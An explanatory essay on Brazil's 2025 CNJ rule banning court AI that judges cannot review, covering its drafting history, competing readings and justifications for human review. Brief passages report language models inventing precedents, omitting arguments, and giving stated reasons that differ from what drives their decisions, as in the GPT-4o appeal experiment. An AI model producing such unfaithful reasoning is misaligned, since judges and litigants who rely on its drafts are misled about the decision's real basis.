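# Brazil's ban on court AI that people cannot review, and the problem of absolute reliance on its outputs

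## What is the rule, and why did Brazil's courts need one?

In March 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, or CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, issued rules on artificial intelligence. One of them bans courts from developing or using an AI tool whose results people cannot review, or one that makes its user absolutely reliant on the result it proposes.

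The ban is item I of Article 10 in the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), or Resolution 615 in English. The other 46 articles deal with how courts build, buy, register, audit and use AI "solutions", the resolution's word for any such tool. Item I, the review ban for short, is only a few lines long. The concern behind it is that a judge who cannot change what a machine proposes is no longer the one deciding the case.

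### The council and the courts it binds

Congress created the CNJ by constitutional amendment in December 2004. It has fifteen members, and the president of the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, chairs it. The council sets common rules on matters such as statistics and computer systems, and it can discipline judges. It does not hear appeals and cannot change judgments. Its resolutions are administrative rules about how courts work, not acts of Congress, but the courts under the council must follow them.

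That covers nearly the whole judiciary. The CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), the council's annual statistical report, lists 27 state courts of justice, 6 regional federal courts, 24 regional labour courts, 27 regional electoral courts and the military courts. Four superior courts sit above them, one for general federal law and one each for labour, electoral and military matters. The state courts had more than three quarters of all pending cases at the end of 2024.

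The Supreme Federal Court is the one court that Resolution 615 does not bind, even though its president chairs the CNJ, which wrote the resolution. Under the constitution, the court hears challenges to the CNJ's acts, and in 2005 it held that the council, being subject to its review, had no power over it or its justices.

### Seventy-five million cases

Brazil's courts ended 2025 with 75.5 million cases pending, 4.3% fewer than a year before, according to Souza and Cockell (2026) in *Correio Jurídico*, citing the CNJ's latest annual report. But 40.9 million new cases arrived during the year, the most since the series began in 2009. Edson Fachin, who presides over both the Supreme Federal Court and the CNJ, put the backlog at practically one case for every two voters, as Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reported.

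There are not many judges to share this. The CNJ counted 18,748 at the end of 2024, and Souza and Cockell give a rate for 2025 of 8.9 per 100,000 inhabitants, against an average of 18 in the European countries that the Council of Europe's commission on judicial efficiency monitors. Nor has the bench grown with the work. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, drew on a private yearbook of the judiciary to compare 2009 with 2025 and found 61% more new cases and 18% more judges. (The yearbook has 16,108 judges in 2025, well below the CNJ's figure for the year before, so the trend is more use here than the level.)

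Yet the courts are keeping up with new cases, closing about 110 in 2025 for every 100 that came in. The average Brazilian judge closed 2,366 cases in the year, compared with 252 for the average European judge. Over about 220 working days, 2,366 cases comes to almost eleven a day, or about 45 minutes each in an eight-hour day with no time set aside for hearings.

The average slightly overstates how rushed judges are, because many cases need no new analysis. Tax enforcement suits, in which the state tries to collect unpaid taxes, make up about 22% of the backlog. One regional federal court closed around 500,000 suits over a workers' severance fund after the Supreme Federal Court settled the underlying question. Judges also have about fifteen staff each, based on the CNJ's figures, and in many chambers assistants already prepare drafts for the judge to correct and sign.

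All of this makes automation attractive. Much of the work is repetitive, much of it is sorting and summarising documents, and judges already sign drafts written by other people. Fachin gave the size of the backlog while launching Atalaia, an AI platform that the CNJ presented as a way to find abusive and mass-produced lawsuits across the country. Brasil 247 reported that he said the technology would not replace judges. The backlog is also a reason why a rule about review might be needed, since a court with 45 minutes for a case has a strong reason to use AI but little time to check its output.

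### Classifiers and language models

How hard AI is to check depends on the kind of system. For courts, the important difference is between classifiers and large language models.

A classifier sorts things into categories. Its developers collect documents that people have already labelled, such as petitions marked "tax enforcement", "pension" or "consumer dispute", and a program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible. Given a new petition, the classifier returns one label from the fixed list, usually with a score for how strongly the document fits. A clerk who knows the categories can often check the label in a minute. The court can also test the classifier on a few thousand petitions that were not used to build it and measure how often it is wrong.

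Even a classifier that was 98% accurate would mislabel about 800,000 of the 40.9 million cases that arrived in 2025. Most of these errors would be harmless and someone would correct them later, but only if the system lets people reclassify cases.

Developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. It can then summarise a file or draft a ruling in several pages of fluent prose, but there is no fixed list of answers to check those pages against. The draft may cite a precedent that does not exist, or leave out the one argument the losing party relied on, and still read smoothly. To catch the omission, a judge has to go back to the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

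### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

The CNJ's earlier rules on AI, Resolution 332, date from 21 August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the preamble to Resolution 615, the CNJ explained that the earlier rules had focused on the tools then available for managing cases and making the courts more effective, and needed updating to cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to the newspaper Tribuna de Minas, the 2020 rules did not provide for AI that drafts judicial decisions.

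On 30 November 2023 the council set up a working group to study generative AI and propose rules for it. Judges, lawyers, specialists and civil society groups made suggestions at a public hearing from 25 to 27 September 2024. A draft that the CNJ (2024) released that month seems to have been framed as amendments to Resolution 332, but the final text replaces that resolution.

The council approved the new rules unanimously on 18 February 2025 (CNJ, 2025). The vote followed a year of public contributions, according to the notice reprinted in *CNJ aprova resolução regulamentando o uso da IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) by TRT-9, the regional labour court of Paraná. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the council member who steered the text through, summed it up by saying that "no one will be judged by a robot".

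The resolution is dated 11 March 2025, and the CNJ published it on 14 March. It took effect 120 days after publication, in July 2025, when Resolution 332 lapsed. Courts had twelve months from publication to make existing projects comply, whether those were still in development or already in use. The deadline therefore fell in March 2026, about eight months after the rules took effect.

### Three classes of risk

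Resolution 615 sorts AI tools into three classes by purpose, and the ban on tools that people cannot review belongs to the strictest class.

| Class | What it means for courts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | They may neither develop nor use the tool | A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as grounds for a ruling |
| High risk | They may use it, with regular audits, continuous monitoring and an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights | A program that weighs the evidence in a contested case |
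| Low risk | They may use it, with periodic checks that it still belongs in this class | A program that transcribes recordings, with a person making the final corrections |

Besides the review ban, Article 10 forbids tools that profile people to predict crime or justify rulings in labour cases, tools that rank people by conduct, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are, and tools that read emotions from biometric data. The English translation, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025, of March 11, 2025* (2025), leaves out the part about labour cases. The article bans all four kinds of tool on the ground that they pose an excessive risk to information security, citizens' fundamental rights or the independence of judges.

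The court that builds or buys a tool decides which class it falls into. The National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary, which helps the CNJ apply the resolution, can reclassify the tool.

Some of these decisions will be awkward, most obviously those about drafting. The annex to the resolution classes a tool as high risk if it reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. A tool that produces supporting text for a ruling is low risk, provided that the judge supervises it, settles the final version and has given the instructions, above all on the merits of the case. The same language model could do both. If the judge has already decided for the claimant and asks for a draft saying so, the use looks low risk, but if the judge uploads the file and asks who should win, it looks high risk, even though the two drafts might be identical. The classification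 matters in practice because Resolution 615 bars private or external language models from high-risk work.

The resolution bans AI tools that people cannot review, and it also makes human review a condition for classifying a drafting tool as low risk, which brings lighter treatment. A court that stopped supervising the drafts would lose its grounds for that classification.

### Training, development and use

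The ban on AI that people cannot review applies to three stages: training, development and use. In training, a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples. Development covers the rest of the work of building the system, such as choosing the task, collecting and labelling documents, testing the results and designing the screen that shows them. Engineers usually count training as part of development, but Article 10 lists the two separately. Use begins when a judge or clerk works with the system on real cases.

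Mistakes can enter at any of these points. Suppose a court wants a classifier to pick out urgent health claims, such as a patient's suit for a medicine. If nearly all the training examples came from lawyers in large cities, the program may miss a claim that a patient wrote by hand without a lawyer. During development, someone must set the score at which a claim counts as urgent, and a threshold that looks cautious could leave sick people in the ordinary queue. In use, a clerk may see the label "not urgent" and never open the document. A judge who reviews only the finished output would have trouble noticing the first two problems, because the missing claims never reach the judge.

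Engineers and lawyers often call the safeguard at the stage of use a "human in the loop", meaning that the machine's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. The term covers a draft ruling that has no force until a judge signs it, but it would not cover a program that dismissed late appeals by itself, even if the losing party could complain to a judge afterwards.

A person who can review an AI's output may not actually check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and even diligent judges are prone to it. Someone who has read fifty good drafts in a row has a fairly sensible reason to skim the next one, and a quota of eleven cases a day gives them another. A tool can therefore formally comply with the ban on unreviewable AI by having an edit button on every screen, even if its users hardly ever press it. The resolution addresses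 this danger mainly through education. Article 3 calls on courts and their training schools to continuously teach judges and staff about the risks of automation and how to read AI results critically.

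## What exactly does the ban cover?

The ban is a single sentence with two clauses, and a tool that falls under either is unlawful. The review clause forbids tools that do not allow human review of their proposed results throughout training, development and use. The reliance clause forbids tools that make the user absolutely dependent on the proposed result, without the possibility of changing or reviewing it ("sem possibilidade de alteração ou revisão").

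The ban's scope is unclear mainly because of the word "possibility". Suppose a judge can edit AI-generated drafts but signs two hundred of them in a morning without reading or changing any. Whether the ban covers that court depends on whether "possibility" means that the judge is able to change the drafts or that there is some prospect of the judge doing so. The CNJ's earlier drafts of the ban help somewhat in deciding between these readings.

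### Solutions, users and review

Several words in the sentence are looser than they look. The ban applies to "solutions", which the resolution never defines, although it defines an AI "system" at some length. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, a commentary in a federal court's law journal, noted that the CNJ switched between "solution", "system" and "model" and sometimes treated them as synonyms. Tamer takes "solution" as the general term, which covers finished systems with a screen for ordinary users and also bare models that only a court's technical staff handle. This seems right, because the ban applies during training, when there is no screen and no judge. (Articles 32 and 33 use the same Portuguese word, "solução", for the answer that an AI proposes in a case, which does not help.)

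Article 4 defines a user as a person who uses an AI system and controls its functions. Judges, court staff and others who work for the courts are internal users, while lawyers, prosecutors, court experts and the parties are external users. The reliance clause refers only to "the user", which could mean either kind. If it protected external users, it would outlaw almost every tool in the courts, because a party can rarely change an output and has to ask someone at the court to do it. The CNJ presumably meant internal users, as it did in Article 32, which protects the autonomy of internal users alone. Internal users include clerks, so a tool whose labels a clerk can correct could satisfy the reliance clause even if the judge never sees those labels.

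The Portuguese word for review, "revisão", can mean either looking something over or revising it. The difference matters when a system shows a judge a draft but does not allow edits. Article 4 defines "contestability" as the possibility of questioning and reviewing AI results, which suggests that reviewing goes beyond raising a doubt. Article 34 also requires court systems to let the competent judge modify anything the AI produces, where applicable. A read-only draft should therefore fail the review clause.

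### What changed between the drafts

The draft that the CNJ released in September 2024 forbade tools that create "vinculação absoluta", or absolute binding, of the user to the result. In law, a judge must follow a binding result even if they disagree with it. Statutes bind judges in this way, but a court expert's report does not, however persuasive it is.

In the draft that its working group approved on 12 December, the CNJ (2024) replaced "binding" with "dependência absoluta" (absolute dependence) and added the closing words about no possibility of change or review. People can depend on a map or an accountant without any duty to obey, so "dependence" is broader than "binding" and covers how people behave in practice. But the closing words narrow the clause by tying the dependence to a result that nobody can change. It is hard to tell whether the working group wanted a wider rule or a narrower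 one, and it may only have wanted to explain what "absolute" meant.

The text the CNJ put to the vote on 18 February 2025 kept the December wording of this item. Every version up to that point had required that people be able to review both the data used ("os dados utilizados") and the results, but the published version omits the data.

| Version | What people must be able to review | Forbidden effect on the user |
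|---|---|---|
| Draft of September 2024 | The data used and the proposed results | Absolute binding to the result |
| Draft of 12 December 2024 | The data used and the proposed results | Absolute dependence, without the possibility of change or review |
| Text put to the vote on 18 February 2025 | The data used and the proposed results | Absolute dependence, without the possibility of change or review |
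| Text published on 14 March 2025 | The proposed results | Absolute dependence, without the possibility of change or review |

The shorter wording appears in the official gazette of 14 March 2025, where the CNJ published the resolution, and in the council's own copy, so it is not a copying error on one website. Tamer also quotes the item without the data. The CNJ has not restored the missing words. The only amendment so far appears to be the CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), which changed the membership of the National Committee but did not change Article 10.

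In the resolution, the CNJ gave no reason for the deletion, and there seems to be no public explanation elsewhere. The councillors may have agreed to it at the February session, or someone may have made the change while preparing the text for publication.

Other late edits give a hint. Between the vote and publication, the CNJ added "whenever technically possible" to the definition of auditability and to the duty to keep automatic logs of high-risk tools. In the February text, courts had to correct a tool that was too opaque "as soon as possible". In the published one they must do so whenever technically possible. The National Committee's "minimum" standards of transparency lost the word "minimum" and now have to respect the state of the art. It looks as if somebody went through the text and softened duties that a court might be unable to meet. (Not every late edit was of this kind. The National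 Committee's yearly overview of AI in the courts, which was to cover only generative AI, now covers all of it.)

A plausible reason for removing the data requirement from Article 10 is that it contradicted other provisions, though this is a guess. Companies that sell language models often do not disclose their training data, yet Articles 19 and 20 let judges and courts use such models. Article 23 also excuses courts from depositing databases and source code when intellectual property licences prevent sharing them on Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for registering AI tools. The February text had the same provisions, so, read literally, it allowed commercial language models in one chapter and banned most of them in another.

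### The English translation

The English translation on the Council of Europe's website, the CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), still requires human review of "the data used". It looks like a translation of the final text because it has the March date, mentions the February vote, and includes the duty to train judges in the risks of automation, which was not in the December draft.

In the English translation, the first item of Article 10 is almost identical to the one in the English version of the December draft, which the CNJ (2024) also published. The translation also lacks the words about labour cases, which were already in the Portuguese text when the council voted. Most likely, someone updated the December translation article by article and missed this one. The English phrase "the data used" is therefore poor evidence of what the CNJ decided in March.

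Anyone who knows the rule only in English will think that Brazilian courts may not use a tool unless people can examine its data. The phrase "absolute reliance" also differs slightly in meaning from "dependência absoluta". In English, a judge who trusts a tool too much is relying on it, while "dependence" is closer to having no alternative. An English reader may therefore think the ban is wider than the Portuguese supports.

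### What the deletion changes

The resolution still covers data elsewhere. Article 32 requires that the models available to judges and staff allow detailed review of the content they generate and the data used to prepare it. Users must also have access to the premises and method behind the output, and must not be bound by the answer. Other articles, on keeping and curating training data, also remain in force.

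But Article 32 is a weaker substitute. Its reference to the data used to prepare a particular output most naturally means the documents behind that output, such as a medical report that a tool summarised. The February wording of Article 10 put "the data used" next to the "cycle of training, development and use", so it plainly covered the examples the model had learned from. A judge can check a summary against the medical report without learning anything about those examples.

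If a tool falls under Article 10, the court must discontinue it and record the reasons on Sinapses. If an audit finds a breach of another rule, the National Committee sets a deadline for fixing it. The February text would have banned a tool whose data nobody could examine, but the published text treats this as a defect that the court may be able to fix.

### A narrow reading and a wide one

On the narrow reading, the ban covers only a tool that technically prevents people from reviewing or changing its results. Under this reading, a drafting tool that lets users edit its drafts is lawful, even in a court where everyone signs them unread. On the wide reading, the ban also covers a tool that in practice removes the user's judgement, even if it allows editing.

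The wording mostly favours the narrow reading. The review clause covers tools that "do not allow" review, and a tool with an edit button does allow it. The reliance clause forbids only absolute dependence, and it ends with the words about possibility. A judge who changes one draft in five hundred depends on the tool in the ordinary sense, but not absolutely.

Elsewhere in the resolution, the CNJ used different words to require people to do the checking, not just to be able to do it. Article 34 requires that court systems *demand* human supervision and *permit* modification. The annex on low-risk uses allows a transcription tool if a responsible person carries out the final review, and a sorting tool if a responsible person supervises it. The September draft had neither condition. The CNJ added both during the same months in which it tied the reliance clause to the possibility of change. This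 suggests that it saw actual supervision and the possibility of change as separate questions.

A practical argument also supports this view. Courts should preferably classify a tool while they are still testing it, or, for a low-risk tool, when they start using it. At that point a developer can check whether drafts are editable, but nobody can yet check whether judges will edit them.

Supporters of the wide reading can reply that the narrow one makes the reliance clause redundant. If the review clause already bans every tool whose results people cannot revise, a second clause about results that people cannot change adds almost nothing. This argument is reasonable, since lawyers usually assume that each part of a rule has its own effect, but it is weaker here because the resolution repeats itself. Articles 32, 33 and 34 each provide, in slightly different terms, that the AI only proposes and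 a person makes the final decision.

A better but inconclusive argument comes from the second paragraph of Article 10, which requires a court to discontinue any tool that comes to fall under a ban "over the course of its use". This could refer to a tool that becomes unlawful because of how people treat it, with no change to its code. But it also fits the narrow reading, since an update might remove the editing function, or a court might start using an ordinary classifier to profile defendants, which another ban in the same article covers.

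The wide reading is most persuasive when it stays close to the word "possibility". Suppose a tool shows the judge each draft for thirty seconds and then files it unless the judge objects. It has an edit button, but nobody could read a ten-page ruling in that time, so it would be strange to say the tool allows review. If "possibility" means a real possibility, with enough time and access to the file, the ban covers some tools that the crudest version of the narrow reading would allow. It still would not cover a tool whose output the judge had every opportunity to check but did not.

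### Testing both against the purposes

Citizens' fundamental rights support the wide reading more clearly than the other two interests that Article 10 protects. If someone loses a pension because a program misread a date, the harm is the same whether the judge was unable to correct the draft or could have corrected it but never opened it.

It is less clear whether relying on the software undermines judicial independence. A judge who cannot change the software's result has lost the freedom to decide, but one who signs an editable draft without reading it still has that freedom. Failing to use it seems more like a breach of duty. The answer might change if the court's quotas left no time for reading, because the pressure would then come from outside the judge's chambers.

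Information security does little to settle what the ban covers. A person may notice that someone has tampered with the tool, but only if they actually read its drafts. But the resolution deals with security mainly through encryption, access controls and audits, which do not depend on how one interprets the ban.

Bandeira de Mello promised that robots would not judge anyone, and Tribuna de Minas reported alongside this that a judge would have to analyse, check and revise AI-written drafts. On the narrow reading, the ban on AI that people cannot review does not guarantee this by itself. That depends on other articles, above all the one that forbids using a court-contracted language model to decide cases autonomously, without the judge's verification and review.

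In the case of the two hundred unread drafts, the narrow reading makes the tool lawful but not the judge's conduct. If the ban covers the tool, the court must withdraw it for everyone. Otherwise, the judge who signed the drafts is at fault, and somebody has to discover such failures case by case.

### The exception for decision support

Article 2 lists the foundations of the resolution. Item V is human participation and supervision at every stage of developing and using AI, except when AI serves as an auxiliary tool for making merely accessory or procedural services more efficient and automatic, or for decision support ("para suporte à decisão"). The September 2024 draft required supervision at all stages and had no such exception. It first appears in the December draft, together with the closing words of the reliance clause.

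Read literally, the exception is very broad. Summarising a file, finding precedents and drafting a judgment are decision support, and sorting cases is procedural. If the exception applied to the ban on AI that people cannot review, that ban would cover very little.

The exception probably does not apply to Article 10, because it qualifies the principle in item V and Article 10 contains no exception. A sensible reading of the two together is that a court need not have a person present at every stage of an auxiliary tool's life, but people must still be able to review and change its output. For example, nobody has to watch each run of a program that groups similar appeals. Article 3 similarly lets courts adjust supervision to the tool's risk, level of automation and impact.

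Tamer also draws a firm limit, but bases it on the nature of judging rather than the grammar of the exception. In Tamer's view, no AI may decide the merits of a dispute in a judge's place, or even grant provisional relief such as an urgent order, but courts should welcome tools that gather information or group repetitive suits.

The exception also supports the narrow reading. A council willing to relax supervision of decision-support tools is unlikely to have meant, in the same draft, to ban those tools wherever supervision had become lax. One could object that the exception covers only "auxiliary" tools, and that a tool is no longer auxiliary when its drafts go out unread. That is a fair description of the problem, but it is a better reason to stop applying the exception to such a tool than to stretch Article 10 to cover it.

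On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, provided that "possibility" means a real possibility, although the wide reading better explains why anyone would want the rule.

### Five systems

The two readings agree more often than one might expect.

| System | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| A program that issues orders, with no editing screen | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A drafting tool with a "sign all" button | Lawful | Unlawful if judges routinely sign the drafts unread |
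| A commercial language model with undisclosed training data | Lawful | Lawful if judges exercise their own judgement on its outputs |
| A sorting tool whose labels staff can change | Lawful | Lawful unless staff have stopped checking it |
| A transcription tool with final human review | Lawful | Lawful |

Both clauses of the ban cover a program that finds an unpaid tax bill in a file, writes an order freezing the debtor's bank account and sends it to the bank, if nobody can edit or stop the order. A judge might be able to revoke the order the next day, but the bank would already have acted on a result that no person could review. Later revocation is a more convincing safeguard for a routine step, such as a notice giving a party fifteen days to reply. A notice is easy to withdraw, and the annex treats AI that carries out routine procedural acts as low risk if a responsible person supervises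 it. Even so, a court would be safer if staff could stop the notice before it went out.

Bulk signing is the only one of the five on which the readings clearly lead to different results. A judge who signs 200 drafts in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each. On the narrow reading, the tool is lawful because the judge could have opened and changed any draft.

On the wide reading, whether the ban applies depends on what the drafts are and what the judge did beforehand. If they are 200 identical orders suspending cases until a superior court settles a common question, a judge who has read the template and confirmed that the cases belong together has exercised judgement once for all of them. If they are 200 rulings on individual disability claims, three seconds on each is not enough to learn the claimant's name and diagnosis. The same software could therefore be lawful in one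 court and unlawful in another, which is awkward for a rule about tools. The National Committee could settle the point by taking up one such case.

For a commercial language model, the version of the text matters more than the reading. Under the February wording or the English translation, a model whose training data nobody at the court can examine looks unlawful on either reading. Under the published wording, it is lawful if people can review its outputs. A judge can check a draft against the case file and the law without knowing the model's training data.

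The review clause still covers results during training, and a Brazilian court cannot watch a foreign company train its model. But the clause does not specify who must do the human review, so review by the company's own testers should count. A stricter reading would again outlaw models that Articles 19 and 20 expressly allow. If a licence prevents the court from sharing the data or code, the court must at least name the model, its version and its supplier.

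A case-sorting tool that puts petitions into queues and lets a clerk move them clearly passes on the narrow reading. It is also close to the centre of the Article 2 exception, since sorting is procedural work. On the wide reading, it would be a problem only if staff had stopped looking at the labels altogether. However, correcting a sorting error does not always undo the harm. A clerk who finds a misplaced health claim three months later can move it with one click, but the patient has gone without treatment. The National Committee has to consider this kind of harm when it updates the risk categories, because one of its criteria is whether a harmful result is hard to reverse, especially when a tool moves cases along automatically.

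A tool that transcribes a recorded hearing, with a person making the final corrections, is lawful on both readings of the ban, but the reviewer needs the recording to check the transcript. If the court deleted the recording as soon as the transcript was ready, the reviewer could still edit the transcript but could not tell whether a witness had said "I saw him" or "I never saw him". Even on the narrow reading, it would be hard to call that review.

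## Why should a judge be able to reject what the machine proposes?

The ban on AI that people cannot review comes from the CNJ, an administrative council, rather than from Congress, which limits its possible legal basis. Spohr and Fontanela, in *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução*, defend Resolution 615 as lawful partly because it creates no new rights or duties, which in their view the CNJ has no power to do. If they are right, the ban must spell out a duty that judges already owed the parties. The likely candidates are the duties to give reasons, decide independently, hear the parties and answer for the result. All of them support the ban to some extent, but some would support it much less if the machine made no mistakes.

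### Giving reasons

Article 93, item IX, of Brazil's Constitution voids any judicial decision that does not state its reasons. Article 489 of the Code of Civil Procedure lists rulings that do not count as reasoned, such as those that paraphrase a statute without connecting it to the case, give reasons that would fit any other decision, or fail to address an argument that could have changed the result.

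The argument for review builds on these articles:

1. A judge must give reasons for a decision.
2. The reasons must be the judge's own, in the sense that the judge has considered and accepted them.
3. Nobody can accept a result that they have no power to refuse. They can only pass it on.
4. So a judge who cannot reject the machine's result cannot give proper reasons for it.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Article 489 sets requirements for the text of a ruling, and a language model can write text that meets them. Judges also sign drafts that their assistants wrote, and nobody thinks those rulings are void. But a judge adopts an assistant's draft by reading it and leaving it unchanged, which is meaningful only because the judge could have rejected it. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, emerging way of working with AI, in which language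 models help produce the opinion while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility for the decision.

A more awkward objection is that the reasons judges write down may not be their real ones. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, although sympathy had no legal relevance and none of them mentioned it in their written reasons.

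The machine did no better on this point. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to decide one version of the appeal under five judicial philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time. When they asked for a "legal realist" approach, which gives weight to policy and morality, it used policy and morality to justify the same result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that one obstacle to AI judges is that the reasons they state may not be what drives their decisions.

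The duty to give reasons provides the losing party with a text to attack on appeal and a judge who vouches for it, though it cannot guarantee a true account of how anyone reached the decision. A machine could supply the text, but a judge with no power to reject it could not honestly vouch for it. This argument does not cover routine procedural steps that decide nothing, since they need no reasons and court staff already carry out many of them.

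### Who really decides

The argument from judicial independence is that if judges cannot depart from a tool's proposals, the people who set up the tool decide the cases. For a tool that proposes outcomes for disability claims, for example, people choose the past rulings it learns from, write its instructions on how much weight to give a private doctor's report, and set the score below which it proposes a refusal. But the Constitution gives the power to decide claims to judges, and protects them from outside pressure with life tenure. The people who set up the tool have no such protection, and the parties cannot ask for their removal on the ground of bias.

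Statutes and certain precedents of the Supreme Federal Court already bind judges, but being bound by a tool's instructions would be worse. A statute is public and comes from a body with the authority to make it, while a tool's instructions may be neither public nor authorised. A court could fix much of this by publishing the instructions and having a panel of judges approve them. It still could not foresee every case, and a judge who had to accept the tool's result could not hold that the instructions did not fit the facts, as a judge can at least do with a statute.

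The CNJ's own guidance raises a similar worry. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Ramos, 2026) argues that the council's resolutions produce a "guided free conviction" ("livre convencimento orientado"). Judges remain formally free, but the council's expectations, the risk of discipline and the fear of standing out push them in one direction.

Ramos' main example is the CNJ's protocol for judging with a gender perspective, which began as a recommendation in 2022 and became binding in 2023. In February 2025 the CNJ ruled that a judge deserved censure for letting a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks about the victim and the defence lawyer during a jury trial, and treated the judge's failure to follow the protocol as a breach of duty. (The penalty is on hold because the judge has retired on grounds of disability.)

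The case shows that judges have reason to take resolutions seriously, but it concerned a judge's conduct of a hearing rather than a decision. Ramos also cites a ruling by the state court of Alagoas that used the protocol in its reasoning about a pregnant woman. This ruling is more relevant to how judges decide, although one ruling cannot show that the result would have been different without the protocol. Ramos regards the influence of resolutions on judges as a legitimate part of the CNJ's role and does not think it violates judicial independence.

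Ramos worries that a council which encourages judges to use AI may also encourage them to trust a polished draft without thinking. Ramos acknowledges that Resolution 615 guards against this, citing its ban on absolute reliance. Hidden guidance would be a further problem. Judges can read a resolution, cite it and argue that it does not apply. But if the CNJ put the same guidance into the instructions of a national drafting tool, judges would see only a finished paragraph and might not know that the council had shaped it. The power to reject a draft does little against an influence that judges cannot see, so they also need access to the tool's instructions. Article 32 seems to promise this when it gives users access to the premises and method behind an output.

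### Having someone to persuade

The Constitution guarantees the parties adversarial proceedings, and Article 10 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids a judge to decide on a ground that they have had no chance to address. Both rules exist to let the parties influence the outcome, which they can do only if whoever hears their objections can change the result. If a machine's result decides the case and the judge cannot change it, the judge can listen to the losing party but cannot act on their arguments, and the parties are denied a real hearing.

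This shows that the result must stay open to challenge, but not that a human must hear the challenge. A language model can read the entire file, while a judge with 45 minutes may not be able to. It could issue a provisional ruling, read the parties' objections and then rule again.

Models respond to argument, perhaps too much. Scottish Legal News, in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, reported on research by Maynooth University and University College Dublin in which the quality of the legal arguments could significantly influence every major model tested. This would favour whichever side had the better lawyer. The same is true of human judges, so the important comparison is how much each favours that side.

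A human reviewer is most useful when the machine is working from a wrong fact. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person looked into the result. Running the same check again would presumably have produced the same flag.

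Individual challenges can also make matters worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of automated school grades. If the parents who complain are mostly wealthy and their children's low grades are correct, human reviewers who give in to them will add errors. Something similar could happen in court if parties with good lawyers talked judges out of correct proposals.

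### Someone to answer for it

It is fair to blame people only for what they could have avoided. A judge who had no power to reject a result could not have avoided the error in it. So when a tool that judges cannot review gets a case wrong, either the judge is unfairly blamed or no judge answers for the ruling.

Other people could answer for the machine's mistake. The state could compensate the victim, and the court's managers could explain why they bought the tool. To someone who has lost a pension, money may well matter more than blaming a judge, but it does not replace public criticism of judges or discipline for those who neglect their work. Posner made a similar point about evenly balanced cases, wanting "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Posner accepts that the human may do no better than chance, but wants a person whose decision others can dispute.

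The argument implies that judges need time to review drafts as well as the ability to edit them. A judge with three seconds per draft could hardly have caught an error in one of them. Blaming that judge for the error itself would be nearly as unfair as blaming a judge who could not edit the draft, although it might be fair to blame the judge for signing so quickly, or the court for demanding that speed.

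### A "reserve of humanity"

In *Inteligência artificial e a Resolução CNJ 615/2025*, Gabriel, Porto and Araújo (2025) propose a new fundamental right, the "reserve of humanity" ("reserva de humanidade"), to give the principle a firmer basis. Under this right, AI may support legal reasoning but never replace it.

The proposed constitutional right would bind the Supreme Federal Court, the CNJ and Congress. The current ban on unreviewable AI does not bind the Supreme Federal Court, and the CNJ can repeal it at any time. The right would also belong to the parties, who could use it to challenge a ruling, whereas Article 10 of the resolution is addressed to courts.

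It is hard to draw the line between software that supports legal reasoning and software that replaces it. A judge who signs 200 drafts unread has let the software replace legal reasoning, even though it was only meant to support it. A right phrased in this way would fit the wide reading of the ban better than the narrow one, and would raise the same problem of proof.

It is also unclear whether a party could waive the right. A worker with a small wage claim might prefer a machine's ruling today to a judge's in three years. There is a good case for allowing the waiver if the right exists to give the worker a proper hearing, but one worker's consent is not enough if it exists to stop whoever runs the software from governing the courts.

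For now, the new right might add little in ordinary cases, because the duties to give reasons and hear the parties already seem to require a judge who can reject what the machine proposes. The right would matter more if machines became so good at explaining their rulings and responding to the parties that these duties no longer seemed to require a human.

### The case for letting the machine decide

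In Brazil, it is fairer to compare the machine with a judge who closes almost eleven cases a day than with the careful, unhurried judge whom defenders of human review tend to picture. A claimant may wait years for that busy judge, and another judge in the same courthouse might have decided the same claim differently. If a machine is quicker, treats like cases alike and gets more of them right, a human veto needs a strong justification.

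Eugene Volokh, a law professor, proposes judging the machine by its work. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that if software regularly won opinion-writing competitions against human judges, and was secure against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge, even if no human judgement lay behind its opinions. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it is hard to explain why anyone should prefer judges whose work is demonstrably worse.

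A Stanford experiment comes fairly close to Volokh's test. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The model's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Because the model answered legal questions and did not rule on a disputed file, the result is evidence more about legal explanation than about judging.

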